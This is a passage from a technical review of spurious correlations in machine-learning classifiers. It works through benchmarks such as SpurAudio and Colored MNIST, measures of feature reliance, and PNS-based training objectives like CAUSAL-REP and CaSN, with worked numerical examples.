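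For sound, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026), in *SpurAudio*, mixed recordings such as a cough or a chainsaw with backgrounds such as rain or footsteps. The task is few-shot classification: the system gets one or five labelled clips from each of five new classes and must classify further clips, called queries. In the matched condition, the queries have the same pairings of sound and background as the labelled clips. In the shifted condition, the pairings change and classes share backgrounds. The measure is the accuracy gap:

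Δ = accuracy with matched backgrounds − accuracy with shifted backgrounds

One simple method averages the representations of each class's labelled clips and assigns a query to the class with the nearest average. With a small convolutional network and five labelled clips per class, its accuracy fell 10.8 points, from 71.9% to 61.2%. With one labelled clip per class, it fell only 2.3 points.

The gap also grew with α, a setting that Abu Ayoub and colleagues call the strength of the spurious correlation. In their mixing formula, though, α multiplies the volume of the background. The background is 8 decibels quieter than the main sound at α = 1, and would be only about 2 decibels quieter at α = 2. A larger α makes the background more available, in Hermann and colleagues' sense, without making it occur with the main sound more often. In a separate test, the researchers changed the pairings so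 that every background among one class's labelled clips also appeared in the queries of all the other classes. Accuracy fell further, as one would expect if the background now indicated the wrong class.

Small gaps need careful interpretation. Abu Ayoub and colleagues conclude that every method they tested has a gap, but three of the one-clip gaps for the small network were slightly negative. The largest, −1.6 points, is within the variation between runs. Another came from a method that scored about 41% in both conditions, so it had less accuracy to lose.

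Kontras, Gagaleska and colleagues (2026), in *SynIB*, built a task called Spurious XOR, in which the causal feature is harder to learn. Each example has two inputs of 64 numbers, and each input encodes one random bit. The label is 1 if the bits differ. Six entries of the first input form the shortcut:

shortcut entry = 1.3 × [β(2y − 1) + √(max(0, 1 − β²)) × noise]

At β = 0 these entries are pure noise, and at β = 1 they equal the label up to scale. The strength β controls the signal-to-noise ratio, not the share of examples in which the shortcut is right. A classifier that averages the six entries and takes the sign would be right about 69% of the time at β = 0.2, 86% at 0.4 and 97% at 0.6. At test time, the shortcut is set to its class 0 value in every example, so a classifier that reads only the shortcut always answers 0 and scores 50%.

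With 300 training examples, an ordinary network that combined the two inputs fell to chance on the test once β reached 0.6. At β = 1, it scored about 100% on validation data that still contained the shortcut and 50% on the test. Guessing would also give 50%, but the validation score makes reliance on the shortcut more plausible. Counting how often the network answers 0 would test this directly. Kontras and colleagues compared this network with their method, which penalises confident predictions when parts of one input are masked. The version that learned its own masks scored 83% on the test. But the ordinary network's learning rate was about 33 times higher, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

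### Measuring what a representation encodes

Accuracy describes a network's predictions. Probes and distance correlation describe its representation. Unlike a probe, distance correlation needs no trained classifier. It measures whether examples that are far apart in the representation also tend to differ in the spurious feature S. For every pair of examples i and j, let aᵢⱼ be the distance between their representations and bᵢⱼ the distance between their values of S. From each distance, subtract its row mean and its column mean and add the overall mean, which gives Aᵢⱼ and Bᵢⱼ. Then, for n examples:

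dCov²(Z, S) = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ

dCor(Z, S) = √[ dCov²(Z, S) / √(dCov²(Z, Z) × dCov²(S, S)) ]

The result lies between 0 and 1. In the full population it is 0 only if Z and S are independent, so it can detect nonlinear relationships that ordinary correlation misses. In a finite sample it is usually somewhat above 0 even when Z and S are independent. Yang and colleagues (2023), who developed one of the PNS methods, use this measure on synthetic data to compare a representation with each of the features that generated the input.

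Both measures can be high even when the network has no access to the spurious feature. In the example of dogs and cats, Z could be a single number, 1 for a dog and 0 for a cat, which encodes only the animal. When 95% of the backgrounds match the animal, a probe can recover the background from Z with 95% accuracy, and the distance correlation is 0.9. When 75% match, the accuracy is 75% and the distance correlation is 0.5, and when 50% match, they are 50% and 0. Researchers therefore need to compute these measures on data in which the two features are independent.

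Distance correlation also depends on the relative scale of the entries in Z. Suppose the backgrounds are balanced and Z has two entries, one for the animal and one for the background, each 0 or 1. The distance correlation between Z and the background is 0.82. If the background entry is 0 or 0.1 instead, the distance correlation falls to 0.23. But a probe can recover the background perfectly in both cases, and a final layer can cancel the change by making one weight ten times larger. A training method that lowers distance correlation may therefore have shrunk the spurious feature without removing it.

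A model can encode a feature in Z without relying on it, so even a correct measure of what Z encodes does not measure reliance. Suppose that changing the background moves the representation by a vector d. If the final layer is linear with weights w, the output changes by w·d, which is zero when w is perpendicular to d. Probes and distance correlation can detect that d is not zero even when the output does not change.

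The SpurAudio experiments show how large this difference can be. Abu Ayoub and colleagues combined a frozen audio network, CLAP, with 11 classification methods. Each clip had the same representation under every method, so a probe would have given the same result for all of them. With five labelled clips, every method's accuracy on matched backgrounds was between 94.8% and 97.4%, but the gap ranged from 1.75 to 13.65 points.

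Abu Ayoub and colleagues attribute the differences to geometry. In tests on smaller networks, adding a background shortened the representation but hardly changed its direction, so methods that ignore length should be more robust. This can't fully explain the results for CLAP, where a classifier that compares only directions had a gap of 8.7 points, slightly more than the 8.3 points of the method based on distances to class averages.

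### Changing the spurious feature directly

The most direct measure of reliance is an intervention on the spurious feature. If xᵢ(s) is example i with the spurious feature set to s and everything else unchanged, and h is the classifier, then one measure is the share of predictions that change:

reliance = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ(s)) ≠ h(xᵢ(s′))]

The term in brackets is 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 otherwise. In the example with dogs and cats, swapping grass and tiles changes all of the background classifier's predictions and none of the object classifier's, at all three spurious strengths. The measure needs no labels, and it can detect changes that accuracy misses. If a new background corrects 50 out of 1,000 predictions and makes 50 others wrong, accuracy stays the same even though 10% of the predictions have changed. Comparing output probabilities instead of final predictions would also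 reveal smaller effects.

The main difficulty is changing one feature and nothing else. Recolouring a digit in Colored MNIST is easy, but replacing the background of a photograph can leave visible traces or alter the edges of the object. Removing a feature also differs from replacing it. When Abu Ayoub and colleagues removed the backgrounds from the queries, accuracy was higher than with shifted backgrounds but lower than with matched ones. The higher accuracy suggests that the shifted backgrounds were misleading. The lower accuracy relative to matched backgrounds is harder to interpret, because the queries without backgrounds also differed from the labelled clips, which still had them.

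An intervention also measures reliance only for the feature values and images that the researchers choose. For example, if a network uses the background only when the animal is hard to see, a test set of clear photographs will give a lower estimate of reliance than a set of blurred ones.

### How the choice of hyperparameters changes the result

Researchers usually train a method with several values of settings such as the learning rate or the weight of a penalty, then keep the model with the best accuracy on validation data. On Colored MNIST, the source of the validation data can determine whether a method appears to work.

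Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tried 20 random settings per method and selected among them in three ways. The test accuracies in the environment with reversed colours were:

| Validation data | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 10.0% | 10.0% |
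| Examples from the test environment | 30.0% | 65.2% |

The accuracies of classifiers that use only colour or only shape explain the first two rows. On validation data that resemble the training data, the colour classifier scores 85% and the shape classifier 75%. Choosing settings by validation accuracy therefore rules out any that make the network ignore colour. Holding out one training environment for validation does not help, because colour matches the label in 80% or 90% of the examples there too. In the test environment, the colour classifier scores 10% and the shape classifier 75%, so choosing by accuracy there favours settings that make the network ignore colour.

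Choosing settings on test data raised ERM's score from 10% to 30% with no change in its objective. Comparing IRM tuned on test data with ERM tuned on training data would show a 55-point advantage for IRM. The advantage is 35 points when both are tuned on test data and essentially nothing when both are tuned on training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete until its developers specify how to choose its settings, and that researchers should disclose any selection on test data and limit how often they consult that data.

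Their results also show why an average over environments can be hard to interpret. They report 52.0% accuracy for ERM on Colored MNIST, which looks like guessing but is the mean of 72.7%, 73.2% and 10.0% from three experiments, each with a different environment held out.

Hyperparameter settings can be very specific. According to *Fishr* (2021), the original IRM experiment used settings from a 50-trial random search, including a penalty weight of about 91,257 and a delay of 190 steps before the penalty reached that weight. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) criticises selecting on the test environment in Colored MNIST as unrealistic, since nobody has such data in advance. In some of its own experiments, the spurious correlation in the validation environment falls between those in the training and test environments.

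On Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses only shape always scores 75%, so it beats one that uses only colour when colour matches the label in fewer than 75% of the validation examples. Colour can still be positively correlated with the label in that validation set. But whoever builds the set must already suspect that colour is spurious, and using it to choose the settings transfers that knowledge to the network.

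A different selection rule may reduce the need for this knowledge. *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization* (2023) tests a rule that minimises another objective instead of maximising validation accuracy, using validation data from the training environments only. Across 12 training methods, this rule consistently selected better models on Colored MNIST than the usual rule. Validation accuracy is least useful when every candidate has fitted the shortcut or the causal feature perfectly. In Spurious XOR at β = 1, the ordinary network and all three versions of the masking method scored about 100% on validation data, while their test scores ranged from 50% to 100%.

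## The theory of necessary and sufficient causes, and what data can reveal about them

We can ask how often the label would change if someone switched a feature on or off, instead of how well the feature predicts the label. Pearl defined three probabilities of this kind in 1999. In *Probabilities of Causation*, which first appeared in 2000, Tian and Pearl (2013) worked out how much data can reveal about them.

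### Necessity and sufficiency

Let Z be 1 if a photograph has some feature and 0 if it does not, and let Y be 1 if its label is "dog". Write Y(1) for the label the photograph would have with the feature and Y(0) for the label it would have without it. Then:

- The probability of necessity, PN = P(Y(0) = 0 | Z = 1, Y = 1), is the share of photographs with both the feature and the label that would lose the label if they lost the feature.
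- The probability of sufficiency, PS = P(Y(1) = 1 | Z = 0, Y = 0), is the share of photographs with neither that would gain the label if they gained the feature.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency, PNS = P(Y(1) = 1, Y(0) = 0), is the share of all photographs whose label would follow the feature both ways.

If a photograph's label follows the feature, the photograph has either both or neither. PNS is therefore a weighted sum of the other two:

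PNS = P(Z = 1, Y = 1) × PN + P(Z = 0, Y = 0) × PS

Of the 1,000 photographs from before, 500 show dogs, and 350 of those dogs face the camera. Adding a dog's face to any of the 500 photographs without a dog would make annotators answer "dog", so PS is 1. If removing a face erases the dog in half of the cases and turns its head away in the other half, PN is 0.5, because annotators still recognise a dog with its head turned. PNS is then 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.675. For grass, all three probabilities are 0.

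Wang and Jordan use these probabilities to define two properties of a good representation. They measure non-spuriousness by PS, because adding a dog's face to a picture without a dog produces the label "dog" and adding grass does not. They measure efficiency, the absence of redundant features, by PN. In their example, removing one leg from a picture of a dog removes the combined feature "dog face and four legs" but leaves a dog in the picture, so the combination is not necessary for the label. A representation with a high PNS has both properties.

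Their definitions also cover representations with many entries and many possible values. "Feature present" becomes "Z equals the value z that this image has", and "feature absent" becomes an average over all other values, weighted by how often they occur. For a dataset, they multiply the PNS values of the examples. They also define a conditional PNS for a single entry, computed by changing that entry and holding the others fixed. If one entry causes the label and a second entry is a nearly exact copy of the first, the two together have a high PNS, but the second has a low PNS conditional on the first.

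PS alone may not capture non-spuriousness. *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) gives pointed ears as a necessary but insufficient cause of the label "cat", since foxes have them too. Adding pointed ears to a picture would rarely make it a picture of a cat, so their PS is low even though they are not spurious. Wang and Jordan simulate the same kind of case, with a label that depends on two features both being present. They describe each feature as insufficient, but count both as non-spurious because each has a positive PNS conditional on the other. In practice, then, they treat a feature as spurious when its conditional PNS is zero.

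These probabilities can also mislead when used to explain a single outcome. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, imagine a bank that checks men's credit scores and rejects all women without a check. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit, and would still reject her if only her gender or only her credit were different. PN, PS and PNS give her credit about as much responsibility as her gender, although the bank never checked her credit. This matters less for choosing features, because credit does affect the bank's decisions about men.

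### From counterfactuals to observed frequencies

A training set contains each photograph only once, with the feature or without it, so it never shows both Y(1) and Y(0). To see what can still be learned, divide the photographs into four types according to how their labels would respond:

| Type | Label with the feature | Label without the feature | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the feature | dog | no dog | r |
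| Always "dog" | dog | dog | a |
| Never "dog" | no dog | no dog | n |
| Opposes the feature | no dog | dog | c |

PNS is r. If we gave every photograph the feature, the share labelled "dog" would be P(y | do(z)) = r + a. If we removed it from every photograph, the share would be P(y | do(not z)) = a + c. Subtracting one from the other cancels a and leaves r − c. Therefore:

PNS = P(y | do(z)) − P(y | do(not z)) + c ≥ P(y | do(z)) − P(y | do(not z))

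The PNS methods depend on this lower bound. Wang and Jordan prove it in the same way for representations with any number of values. PNS also has an upper bound, the smaller of P(y | do(z)) and 1 − P(y | do(not z)), because r cannot exceed r + a or r + n.

Two assumptions turn the bound into something a training set can supply. Monotonicity means that adding the feature never removes the label, so c = 0 and PNS equals the difference between the two interventions. Exogeneity means that intervening on the feature gives the same label frequencies as observing it, so P(y | do(z)) = P(y | z) and P(y | do(not z)) = P(y | not z). Together they give:

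PNS = P(y | z) − P(y | not z)

If only monotonicity fails, the observed difference underestimates the true PNS but is still a valid lower bound. If exogeneity fails, the observed difference can be far above the true PNS, so a large difference does not guarantee a large PNS.

The earlier example with grass shows how much the answer depends on exogeneity. There, 450 of the 500 dog photographs and 50 of the 500 others have grass, but editing the grass leaves the share of dogs at 0.5. Tian and Pearl's formulas then give these ranges:

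| Information used | Possible PNS of grass |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 0 to 0.9 |
| Edited photographs | 0 to 0.5 |
| Original and edited photographs | 0 to 0.1 |
| Edited photographs, assuming monotonicity | 0 |
| Original photographs, assuming exogeneity | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Original photographs, assuming exogeneity and monotonicity | 0.8 |

The true value is 0. The last two rows exclude it because exogeneity is false for grass. The third row is narrower than the two above it because the edited and original photographs constrain different things. The edited photographs show that r = c. The originals show that at most 10% of the photographs can be of the type that opposes the feature, since such a photograph must have grass and no dog, or a dog and no grass.

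Without edited photographs or an assumption of exogeneity, the lower bound on PNS is always 0, which *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) calls vacuous. Tian and Pearl show that adding monotonicity does not help with purely observational data. They also object to epidemiologists using names such as "attributable risk" for comparisons of P(y | z) and P(y | not z), because a statistical relationship measures attribution only under causal assumptions. The same objection applies to calling a training objective PNS when it computes the difference between these probabilities.

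Later work has extended the bounds but still needs causal information. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, prove that a single formula combining experimental and observational data gives the tightest possible bounds for variables with any finite number of values. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens bounds by using whatever is known about the causal diagram. A more expressive model cannot replace such knowledge because, as Urbaniak and colleagues point out, many mechanisms can still fit the same observations equally well.

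### A case in which conditioning exposes the spurious feature

Wang and Jordan test the bound in a simulation with a known cause, Z₁, which is 1 with probability 0.4. The label Y is a copy of Z₁, flipped 20% of the time. Z₂ is also a noisy copy of Z₁, but it has no effect on the label. They vary the flip rate of Z₂, which is 10% here.

For the cause, the observed difference is:

P(Y = 1 | Z₁ = 1) − P(Y = 1 | Z₁ = 0) = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.60

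For Z₂, we first need to know how well it indicates Z₁. Z₂ is 1 in 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42% of examples. Among these, Z₁ is 1 in 0.36/0.42 = 85.7%. Among the examples with Z₂ = 0, Z₁ is 1 in 0.04/0.58 = 6.9%. The label is 1 with probability 0.2 + 0.6 × P(Z₁ = 1), so:

P(Y = 1 | Z₂ = 1) − P(Y = 1 | Z₂ = 0) = 0.714 − 0.241 = 0.47

The spurious feature, Z₂, scores 0.47, nearly as high as the cause, Z₁. Its true PNS is 0, so 0.47 is not a lower bound. Exogeneity fails for Z₂ because Z₁ influences both Z₂ and the label. Wang and Jordan observe that this unconditional score rises as Z₂ becomes more like Z₁, and describe Z₂ as a better "surrogate" for the cause. That reasonably describes a good predictor, but PNS is meant to measure whether a feature is a necessary and sufficient cause of the label.

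Holding Z₁ fixed corrects the error. Whatever the value of Z₂, the label is 1 with probability 0.8 when Z₁ = 1 and 0.2 when Z₁ = 0. The conditional bound is therefore 0 for Z₂ given Z₁, and it stays at 0.60 for Z₁ given Z₂.

Even for the cause, the bound does not determine PNS. Suppose a hidden error, fixed for each example, determines whether the label copies Z₁ (80% of examples) or reverses it (20%). The true PNS is then 0.8. But the same data could arise if the label copied Z₁ in 60% of examples, was 1 regardless of Z₁ in 20%, and was 0 regardless of Z₁ in 20%, which would make the PNS 0.6. No amount of data on Z₁ and Y can distinguish these mechanisms.

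The flipped labels also cause a problem when we score a whole dataset by multiplying the lower bounds for its examples. For an example with Z₁ = 1 and Y = 0, the bound is P(Y = 0 | Z₁ = 1) − P(Y = 0 | Z₁ = 0) = 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A product of lower bounds is guaranteed to be a lower bound on the product of the true values only if none of the bounds is negative, and a fifth of the examples in this simulation have negative bounds.

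Conditioning also works only if the representation captures the cause accurately. Suppose it contains W, a copy of Z₁ with its own 10% error rate, instead of Z₁. The difference for Z₂ is then 0.35 when W = 1 and 0.24 when W = 0, because Z₂ still provides information about Z₁ that W lacks. Similarly, if a network recognises a dog's face only when the dog looks at the camera, grass could remain informative about the label after we hold the face feature fixed.

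When monotonicity fails, a cause can show no observed difference at all. In Spurious XOR, the label is 1 if two random bits differ. Each bit alone has an observed difference of 0, because switching it on changes the label from 0 to 1 in half of the examples and from 1 to 0 in the other half. Each bit's true PNS is 0.5. A shortcut that agrees with the label in 60% of examples would have an observed difference of about 0.2, higher than that of either causal bit. Here, too, conditioning on the other bit reveals the effect.

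### A case in which the estimate prefers the spurious feature

In Colored MNIST, as Arjovsky and colleagues built it, the label causes the spurious feature, and the results change completely.

Assume the two labels are equally common, and let S = 1 if the digit is 5 or more. The label agrees with S in 75% of examples, so the observed difference for shape is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. Colour agrees with the label in 85% of the pooled training examples, so its observed difference is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. Recolouring a digit would not change its label, so the true PNS of colour is 0.

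Holding shape fixed does not help this time. For digits of 5 or more:

- With the colour that indicates label 1, the label is 1 with probability (0.75 × 0.85)/(0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15) = 0.944.
- With the other colour, the label is 1 with probability (0.75 × 0.15)/(0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.85) = 0.346.

The difference is 0.60, for the smaller digits too. Colour predicts the label even when shape is known because colour depends on the label, including its random errors. If we instead hold colour fixed, the difference for shape falls from 0.50 to 0.29, so conditioning increases colour's lead over shape. The difference for shape falls because colour is an effect of the label, and holding an effect fixed distorts the estimate for the cause.

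Wang and Jordan use a dataset with the same name but a different construction. They colour each digit according to the digit itself and flip 25% of the labels independently of colour, so the colour knows nothing about the errors. The following table compares the three cases, with colour matching the digit in 90% of examples in their version:

| Observed difference | Z₁ and Z₂ | Colored MNIST, Wang and Jordan | Colored MNIST, original |
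|---|---|---|---|
| Causal feature | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Spurious feature | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Causal feature, spurious one held fixed | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Spurious feature, causal one held fixed | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

A method could therefore maximise the conditional bound exactly and succeed on Wang and Jordan's version, yet still select colour on the original. The pooled data give no sign of this failure, but comparing the two training environments does, since the difference for colour is 0.6 in one and 0.8 in the other, while for shape it is 0.5 in both.

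### When a single dataset is enough

Wang and Jordan do not assume that every feature is exogenous. They assume that nothing outside the image influences both the image and its label, and then correct for the common cause C that makes the pixels vary together. Their identification theorem gives the effect of setting a feature f(X) to the value z as an average over C:

P(Y | do(f(X) = z)) = ∫ P(Y | f(X) = z, C) P(C) dC

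Suppose that half of the photographs show a park and half show a street. In the park photographs, 90% have grass and 90% have a dog, independently of each other. In the street photographs, both figures are 10%. Over all the photographs, the probability of a dog is 0.82 with grass and 0.18 without, a difference of 0.64. Within the park photographs, the probability of a dog is 0.9 with or without grass, and within the street photographs it is 0.1 with or without grass. The average difference within the two groups is therefore 0, which is the correct effect of grass.

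The theorem requires three conditions:

- **Pinpointability.** The pixels must determine C. In the example, one must be able to tell parks from streets by looking at the image. This is plausible if a few hidden factors generate a very large number of pixels.
- **Positivity.** The pixels on which the feature depends must be able to take all their possible values at every value of C. If every park had grass and no street did, we could never see how grass affects labels within either kind of scene.
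- **Observability.** Every combination of values of those pixels must have a positive probability. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal, the data cannot show what the label would be if they differed.

The need for observability explains why the correction is necessary. Even if the image fully determines the label, the data can reveal P(Y | X), the probability of the label given all the pixels, only in the tiny part of the space of possible pixel values that real images occupy. Outside that part, P(Y | X) could be anything. If pixels 1 and 2 are always equal in training, a rule that uses pixel 1 and a rule that uses pixel 2 make identical predictions on the training images but may disagree on new ones. Wang and Jordan therefore consider only features that depend on a small set of pixels whose values can vary freely.

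Pinpointability and positivity are in tension. Pinpointability is easier to satisfy when many pixels reveal C, but a feature that uses too many of those pixels is itself determined by C, which violates positivity. Wang and Jordan suggest that positivity is more likely to hold for a feature that depends on a few pixels far from each other. A dog's face probably doesn't fit that description, because it makes hundreds of neighbouring pixels vary together. A model that infers the common cause of the pixels may therefore include the face in C.

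Wang and Jordan acknowledge that their method will miss necessary and sufficient features that also produce correlations among pixels. They expect the problem to be smaller for objects than for backgrounds, because pixels near the edge of an image tend to be more strongly correlated than those in the centre. If they are right, the method separates the dog from the grass partly because grass produces stronger pixel correlations, and the strength of those correlations need not be related to whether the dog or the grass determines the label.

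This may also affect Colored MNIST. Colour changes all the pixels of a digit together, so C may capture colour. If it does, a method that avoids features explained by C would discard colour, even in the original version, where the assumed diagram is false. Tests on the swapped versions of Colored MNIST, in which colour is the stable feature, could show whether this happens.

Even a correctly identified PNS may not carry over to new data, because it depends on the population of images. Wang and Jordan state that the counterfactual definition does not necessarily improve out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Improving OOD accuracy requires an additional assumption about which parts of the distribution stay the same. Yang and colleagues assume that exogeneity holds in both the training and test distributions, and that the relationship between the causal features and the label is the same in both.

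### Features that always occur together

If every dog in the training data stands on grass and nothing else does, no calculation on those data can show which feature determines the label. This corresponds to the case in the simulation where Z₂ equals Z₁. Both features have an observed difference of 0.60, but neither conditional difference can be calculated, because the data contain no example in which Z₁ and Z₂ differ.

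Wang and Jordan show how this case violates their conditions. In their diagram, features that depend on separate sets of pixels must be independent given C. Two identical features can meet this requirement only if C completely determines both. Neither can then vary while C is fixed, so positivity fails for both. In theory, the method excludes both the spurious feature and the causal one, whereas ordinary training would use whichever was more available.

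Strong but imperfect correlations make the estimate noisy. With 1,000 examples and a 10% flip rate, the simulation has about 40 examples with Z₁ = 1 and Z₂ = 0, and the standard error of their average label is 0.06. With a 1% flip rate, there are about 4 such examples and the standard error is 0.20, so a conditional difference of 0.2 for the spurious feature could easily arise by chance. The rare examples that break the correlation also allow gradient descent to learn the causal feature, so PNS estimation and ordinary training become less reliable under similar conditions.

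### Whether labelling from the image justifies the assumptions

Wang and Jordan defend their diagram by restricting it to datasets in which annotators look at each image and label what they see. If the annotators use only the image, nothing else can influence both the image and the label, and the label cannot have produced anything in the image. Wang and Jordan assume this without testing it, but the examples above allow a partial test.

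Under this assumption, individual features can still be confounded even though the image as a whole is not. In the example of 1,000 photographs, the annotators looked only at the images and made no mistakes, yet the observed difference for grass was 0.8 and its true effect was 0, because the design of the image links grass to dogs. The defence therefore supports the diagram, but identification still depends on pinpointability, positivity and observability.

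The defence also fails for several familiar datasets:

- In the original Colored MNIST, the colour follows the label.
- In the skin-lesion data, the surgical ink follows the doctors' diagnosis.
- In Waterbirds, researchers chose each background to match a label that the bird already had.

The same problem would arise if someone collected photographs by searching for "dog" and kept the search term as the label. When the label comes before the image or part of it, the arrow from image to label is wrong. Correcting for C cannot fix this, because the feature is linked to the label by the label's own influence on it, not by the design of the image. Wang and Jordan leave this situation, called anti-causal learning, to future work. How much it matters depends on the dataset. In Waterbirds, the background depends only on the label, and the bird's appearance almost fully determines the label. The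 background therefore adds little information about the label once the bird's appearance is known, unlike colour in the original Colored MNIST.

Annotators may also use the spurious feature. If a distant bird is hard to make out, an annotator may call it a waterbird because it is on water. Water is then a real cause of that label, and an accurate PNS for water would be above zero. This is consistent with Wang and Jordan's definition, which concerns the features that annotators perceive. But a network trained to keep such features would reproduce the annotators' mistakes about the species.

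Tian and Pearl note that exogeneity can be tested by comparing experimental with observational data. The experiment is fairly simple for images. Researchers could edit the feature, show the edited images to annotators who have not seen the originals, and compare the new label frequencies with the old ones. Grass would fail this test, since the frequencies in the earlier example were 90% and 50%. For Colored MNIST, we can calculate the result from how the dataset was built. Among digits with the colour that indicates label 1, 85% have that label, but if every digit were given that colour, only 50% would have label 1, so colour fails. Shape passes, with 75% in both cases.

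Researchers can obtain labels for the same image with and without a feature, which they cannot do with patients. If annotators label consistently, the share of pairs in which the label applies with the feature but not without it directly estimates PNS, without assuming exogeneity or monotonicity. But researchers first have to suspect a particular feature and find a way to edit it. Once they have such pairs, they could also train the network on them directly, which would reduce the need for a bound on PNS.

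## How the training objectives work

A training objective based on PNS needs an estimate of the label an example would have had with a different feature. CAUSAL-REP, Wang and Jordan's algorithm, estimates it from other examples in the dataset. Later methods alter the representation and use the network's prediction from the altered version as the counterfactual label. But a network that relies on grass will change its prediction when the grass is removed, even though an annotator would not change the label.

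### CAUSAL-REP

CAUSAL-REP starts by estimating C, the common cause of the pixels, without using the labels. Wang and Jordan fit a factor model, which describes each pixel as a function of a few hidden numbers plus independent noise. This matches their causal diagram, in which the pixels are independent of each other given C. In the simplest version, pixel l of image i is

xᵢₗ = cᵢ·θₗ + noise

where cᵢ holds the image's hidden numbers and θₗ holds the pixel's weights. For their image experiments, they use a variational autoencoder, a neural-network factor model, with 64 hidden numbers.

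They then check whether each image determines its hidden numbers almost exactly, as pinpointability requires. In an example with five pixels, they accept the model because the remaining variance in the hidden numbers is below 0.01, a threshold they call subjective. Adding more hidden numbers makes the model fit the images better, but the images then determine those numbers less precisely.

Next, they predict the label from the representation and C together. With a linear model, this is

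Y = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼfⱼ(X) + γ·C + noise

where fⱼ(X) is entry j of the representation. The coefficient βⱼ shows how the label changes with entry j when C and the other entries stay the same. If every entry has mean 0 and variance 1, the logarithm of the conditional PNS bound for entry j is approximately

(n/2σ²) × [βⱼ² + 2βⱼ Cov(fⱼ, γ·C)] + constant

where n is the number of examples and σ² is the variance of the noise.

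For example, suppose D measures how clearly a dog's face is visible and G measures the amount of grass. D and G each equal 0.8C plus independent noise and have variance 1, and the label is D plus noise. A regression of the label on G alone gives G a coefficient of 0.64. Adding C to the regression lowers this coefficient to 0, so the expression in square brackets is 0 for grass. For the dog's face, the coefficient is 1 with or without C, so the expression is 1. Maximising the bound therefore favours the dog's face, even when the representation has only one entry.

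The full objective adds up the log bounds for all d entries and includes two penalties:

maximise over f: Σⱼ log(PNS bound for entry j) + λ × [(1/d) Σⱼ log(1 − R²ⱼ) − α‖W‖²]

R²ⱼ is the share of entry j's variance that C explains, W contains the weights of the function f, and λ and α set the strength of the penalties.

The first penalty is meant to preserve positivity, the condition that a feature can still vary when C is fixed. In the example, R² is 0.64 for both D and G, so each contributes log 0.36 = −1.02. At R² = 0.99, a feature would contribute −4.6, and the contribution falls without limit as R² approaches 1. The penalty doesn't use the label, so it affects a causal feature as much as a spurious one if C explains both equally well. It also partly opposes the PNS bound, whose second term can reward an entry for varying with C.

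The second penalty is meant to preserve observability by making the representation depend on only a few pixels. A penalty on squared weights does not do this reliably, because it tends to spread weight over correlated pixels. If two pixels are identical, for example, a weight of 1 on one of them gives a penalty of 1, but a weight of 0.5 on each gives a penalty of only 0.5. Wang and Jordan also describe a class of functions in which each entry copies at most one pixel, which limits the number of pixels directly.

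Training has an inner and an outer loop because the coefficients β and γ depend on the representation f. The inner loop fits the label model to the current representation, and the outer loop changes the representation to increase the objective. If the label model is linear, the inner step has an exact formula. For other models, the algorithm alternates between one update of the representation and several updates of the label model.

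Afterwards, Wang and Jordan discard C and train a new predictor on the representation alone, because the objective does not ensure that the relationship between C and the label is stable on new data. Without C, the new predictor does not correct for the common cause. If the representation had kept grass and lost the dog's face, grass would again have a coefficient of 0.64. The method therefore depends on having removed the spurious feature from the representation.

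CAUSAL-REP needs no environment labels or edited images, but it needs a factor model that captures C correctly. A version for unlabelled data makes several altered copies of each image and uses the identity of the original image as the label.

### CaSN and the PNS risk

CaSN, the algorithm of Yang and colleagues, uses two encoders. The first turns an input x into a distribution over representations, from which the algorithm draws z. The second turns the same x into an alternative representation, z̄. A linear classifier with weights w predicts a label of 1 or −1 from the sign of w·z or w·z̄. The method then combines two error rates:

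- SF, the sufficiency error, is the probability that the prediction from z is wrong.
- NC, the necessity error, is the probability that the prediction from z̄ is right.

Their sum, SF + NC, is the PNS risk. It equals 1 minus the difference between the accuracy with z and the accuracy with z̄. This follows the formula for PNS under exogeneity and monotonicity, in which PNS is the difference between two probabilities of the true label. The PNS risk uses the classifier's predictions instead.

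Of the 1,000 photographs described earlier, the rule based on grass was correct for 900 and the rule based on the dog's face for 850. Suppose z records the feature and z̄ records its opposite. For grass, SF and NC are both 0.10, so the PNS risk is 0.20. For the dog's face, both are 0.15, so the risk is 0.30. The PNS risk is twice the training error whenever z̄ reverses every prediction, as it does here. Grass therefore has the lower PNS risk, although its true PNS is 0.

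The same calculation is appropriate for explaining a model. *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) applies it to time series classifiers, defining the PNS of a set of segments as the probability that the prediction stays the same with only those segments and changes without them. A high value means that the model uses the segments, which is what an explanation should reveal, but it doesn't mean that they cause the true label.

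### The monotonicity term and the alternative representation

CaSN does not minimise the PNS risk directly. Yang and colleagues define a monotonicity term, M, as the probability that the predictions from z and z̄ agree, and use the upper bound

PNS risk ≤ M + 2SF

This bound comes from the equation PNS risk = M + 2 × SF × NC, which holds for each example but not for averages over a dataset. For grass, M is 0 and SF and NC are both 0.10, so the equation gives 0 + 2 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.02, but the actual risk is 0.20. The upper bound still holds despite this error, and in this case it is exactly 0.20.

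M also does not measure monotonicity as Pearl defined it. Monotonicity fails when the alternative gives the right answer and the original gives the wrong one. In the grass example, this happens in 10% of photographs even though M is 0.

The training objective is

minimise over the first encoder and w, maximise over the second encoder: M + SF + λKL, subject to ‖z − z̄‖ > δ

The maximisation trains the second encoder to find an alternative that leaves the prediction unchanged. The first encoder then has to produce a representation in which such alternatives are hard to find. If this works, the representation should contain little information that is unnecessary for the prediction.

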